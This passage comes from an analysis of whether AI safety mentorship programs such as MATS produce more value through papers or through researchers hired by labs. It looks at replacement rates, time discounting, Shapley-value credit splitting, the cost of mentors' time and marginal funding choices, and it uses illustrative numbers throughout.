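Doubling the assumed time at the lab adds less to the total than extending the acceleration from six months to two years. A longer stay matters only for the one hire in five who would never have joined without the program. For the other four, the program contributes six months however long they stay.

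At *s* = 0.3, people come out ahead if lab work is worth more than about 2.4 times a typical researcher's work. Someone who believes that lab staff have unusual influence over deployed models could easily choose a multiplier of three, but it would be hard to prove. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a reader questioned a similar weight, asking where a tenfold difference in ability came from when every ability setting in the published files was one.

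The value of a paper is just as uncertain. If *q* is between 23% and 59%, the range suggested by the MATS alumni survey, the papers are worth 3.5 to 8.9 researcher-years. Cutting the value of each paper to a tenth of a researcher-year changes the estimate much more, and nobody has measured that value.

The Center for AI Safety counted research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, mainly because an early researcher can do more to shape a small field. If the lab work begins a year after the papers appear, its first year counts as 0.8, its second as 0.64, and so on. The seven hires are then worth only 5.5 researcher-years even when *s* is 1, so the papers are worth more whoever the replacements are.

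The center acknowledged that others might prefer later research, because the most useful safety work may need more advanced AI systems. If each year's delay makes research 20% more valuable, the hires are worth 12.4 before replacement, and people and papers are worth the same when *s* is 0.48.

### One outstanding paper or researcher

The row with one outstanding paper gives that paper the same 40% chance as the others of not existing without the program. That figure is reasonable as an average over 30 papers but odd for a single one. The papers are worth 5.8 in total if another group would certainly have written the outstanding one, and 10.8 if nobody else would have.

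An outstanding researcher can change the result even more. Suppose one of the seven does work worth 10 units a year, while each of the others does 1. The lab's next-best candidate would still do only 0.7, so the outstanding researcher adds 9.3 units a year. Over the usual 1.2 years that makes 11.2 researcher-years, which raises the total for people to 13.3, more than twice the value of the papers.

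But this researcher was probably more likely than the others to reach a lab anyway. If the program only brought their arrival forward by six months, the total for people is 6.8, slightly more than the total for papers. If they would have arrived just as soon without it, the total for people is 2.2. So one person's history can determine whether people or papers have the higher total, and a funder might learn more by investigating that person's career than by surveying everyone else.

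### Papers help people get hired

Adding the totals for people and papers assumes that a program could produce one without the other. But scholars learn to do research by writing the paper, and a lab then uses the paper to judge them. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent said that "the skills I built and workshop paper I produced" had led directly to a job in alignment.

Other alumni also credit a mixture of benefits. When MATS surveyed them again in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A good paper could help with all of these. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

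Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that more than 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety when the program ended. More scholars named it than any other obstacle.

MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process and found that reviewers' judgments of an applicant's publication record were the most consistent signal across cohorts. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. Everything in the applications together explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. If labs select in a similar way, a paper may greatly help someone get an interview without showing very precisely how good they are.

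### The Shapley split

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds when the contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends this method because ordinary counterfactual values often don't add up to the total. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. The project needs both donations, so each donor has a counterfactual value of 15, which adds up to 30. By contrast, Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 7.5 units each, and Newton and Leibniz half the credit for calculus each.

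Now suppose *s* is 1, so that papers and people together are worth 6 + 8.4, or 14.4 researcher-years. Suppose also that a program that published the same papers but trained nobody would be worth 6, and that one that trained the same people but published nothing would be worth only 1, because labs would hire few of them without a paper. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Order | Papers add | Training adds |
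|---|---|---|
| Papers first | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Training first | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| Average | 9.7 | 4.7 |

Simple addition assigns 8.4 researcher-years to people and 6 to papers, but the Shapley value assigns about two-thirds of the total to papers. The difference comes from the 7.4 researcher-years that exist only when the program produces both people and papers, which simple addition assigns entirely to people and the Shapley value splits equally.

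The result depends heavily on the guess that training alone is worth 1. If labs would have hired most of the scholars without a paper, training alone might be worth 7, which would give training 7.7 and papers 6.7. With two contributors, whichever is worth more alone always gets the larger share, so which one gets more depends on how many of the seven a lab would have hired on a mentor's word. At *s* = 0.3, if the value of training alone falls proportionally from 1 to 0.3, papers get 7.1 and training 1.4.

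The split also depends on how many contributors one counts. If none of this could happen without a mentor, the mentor is a third contributor and gets 6.0 of the 14.4, while papers get 5.5 and training 3.0. Sempere found the same problem in an example about a charity that sends vaccination reminders. The charity's share was 250,000 vaccinations when he counted the government as one body, but about 45,000 when he counted it as ten agencies that were all necessary.

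Shapley values can divide credit fairly and still be a bad guide to spending. Sempere describes a job worth 100 units that several equally qualified people could do. With three applicants, the Shapley value credits the organisation with 75 units and each applicant with 8.33, even though the same work would get done if any one applicant withdrew. Similarly, a donor who could have funded a program that another donor had already funded would get some of the credit, even though its money would have changed nothing.

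### The cost of mentors' time

The estimate so far leaves out the time spent on supervision. If Nanda met all 50 of his scholars in pairs, at 18 hours a pair, the meetings took 450 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. Reading applications, judging sprints and commenting on drafts would add a good deal more.

Time spent mentoring comes mostly out of the mentors' research. Of the mentors Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 95% said an extra scholar would have slowed progress on their own projects.

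Each participant could have a research manager, a MATS employee who helped keep projects on track. In the same survey, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors and scholars how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as this help, and how many productive hours it had gained them. The answers implied a rough value for their time. Among those who had gained any hours, it averaged $690 an hour for mentors and $160 for scholars.

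The median scholar communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. At $690 an hour, the mentor's time comes to $13,800 over the ten-week program, more than the scholar's stipend of about $12,000. The figure may be too high, since two scholars in the same meeting would each have counted the hour.

By these valuations, an hour of a mentor's time is worth about 4.3 hours of a scholar's. If a scholar's hour is worth as much as an ordinary researcher's, Nanda's 450 hours are worth about 1.1 researcher-years. If he spent four times as long, his time is worth 4.3 researcher-years, or half of the 8.5 that the basic calculation gives for people and papers together. A funder has to subtract the value of his time from this combined total, because the same meeting improves the paper and trains its authors.

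On average, mentors thought the program had made them 18% better at mentoring, and one estimated that it had brought forward their growth as a mentor by three to six months. But far fewer mentors said it had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS has now moved to three fellowships a year, so it will need more of mentors' time.

### Other omissions

The estimate gives no value to the 43 scholars who weren't doing interpretability at a frontier lab. If the program added an average of seven weeks of useful research for each of them, the total would be about 6 researcher-years, as much as the papers. This is probably the largest omission on the people side. On the papers side, the estimate ignores papers that someone else would have published later, although getting a result a few months early has some value.

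The estimate also leaves out money. MATS offered its Autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. For 50 people over three months, that would come to just under $2 million, or about $230,000 for each of the 8.5 researcher-years, not counting housing, staff or extensions.

Finally, the estimate assumes that lab work does good. If a typical year of it instead does an equal amount of harm, the 2.5 for people becomes −2.5 and the total falls to 3.5. If the papers also speed up dangerous research, the total falls further.

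### Decisions that don't depend on the split

A funder usually has to decide whether to pay for one more scholar, a longer extension or another mentor, and rarely has to choose between papers and people in general. Each option changes the return in both papers and people, so the relevant measure is its marginal value, or how much the total return would rise if the funder paid for it.

Suppose a funder can either extend one scholar's stay by three months or admit a new scholar, at the same cost. The extension would let the scholar finish a paper they would otherwise abandon, worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 researcher-years, and would raise their chance of a lab job by 10 percentage points. The new scholar would do as well as Nanda's average, with 0.6 of a paper and a 14% chance of a lab job. If *h* is the value of one hire, the comparison is

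$$0.2 + 0.1h \quad \text{against} \quad 0.12 + 0.14h$$

The extension is better unless a hire is worth more than 2 researcher-years. A hire is worth 0.36 researcher-years in the basic calculation, and only 1.2 even with no replacement. So two funders who disagree about whether people or papers matter more could still agree to pay for the extension. Checking whether it raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points would be more useful to them than settling that disagreement.

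MATS already makes some decisions this way. In Winter 2023–24 it didn't have enough money for all the scholars its mentors wanted, so it compared the value of one more scholar for each mentor. A newer mentor's first scholar might rank below an experienced mentor's fourth but above their eighth. MATS also cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more scholars. It had heard of one good applicant put off by the lower pay. To judge the cut, a funder needs to know how many such applicants there would be in total and what the extra scholars would produce.

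The value of each additional mentor or scholar changes as a program grows. Rocket and colleagues note that the value of adding a mentor depends on which others MATS has already chosen, since two mentors with similar research may add less than two whose work is complementary. A funder who judged the tenth interpretability scholar a good investment would therefore need a separate estimate for the fiftieth.

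The split matters when a funder has to choose between funding papers and funding training, for example between paying an established researcher to write up a result and paying for a course with no research project. The funder then needs to judge how replaceable the course's graduates would be and how soon someone else would publish the result.
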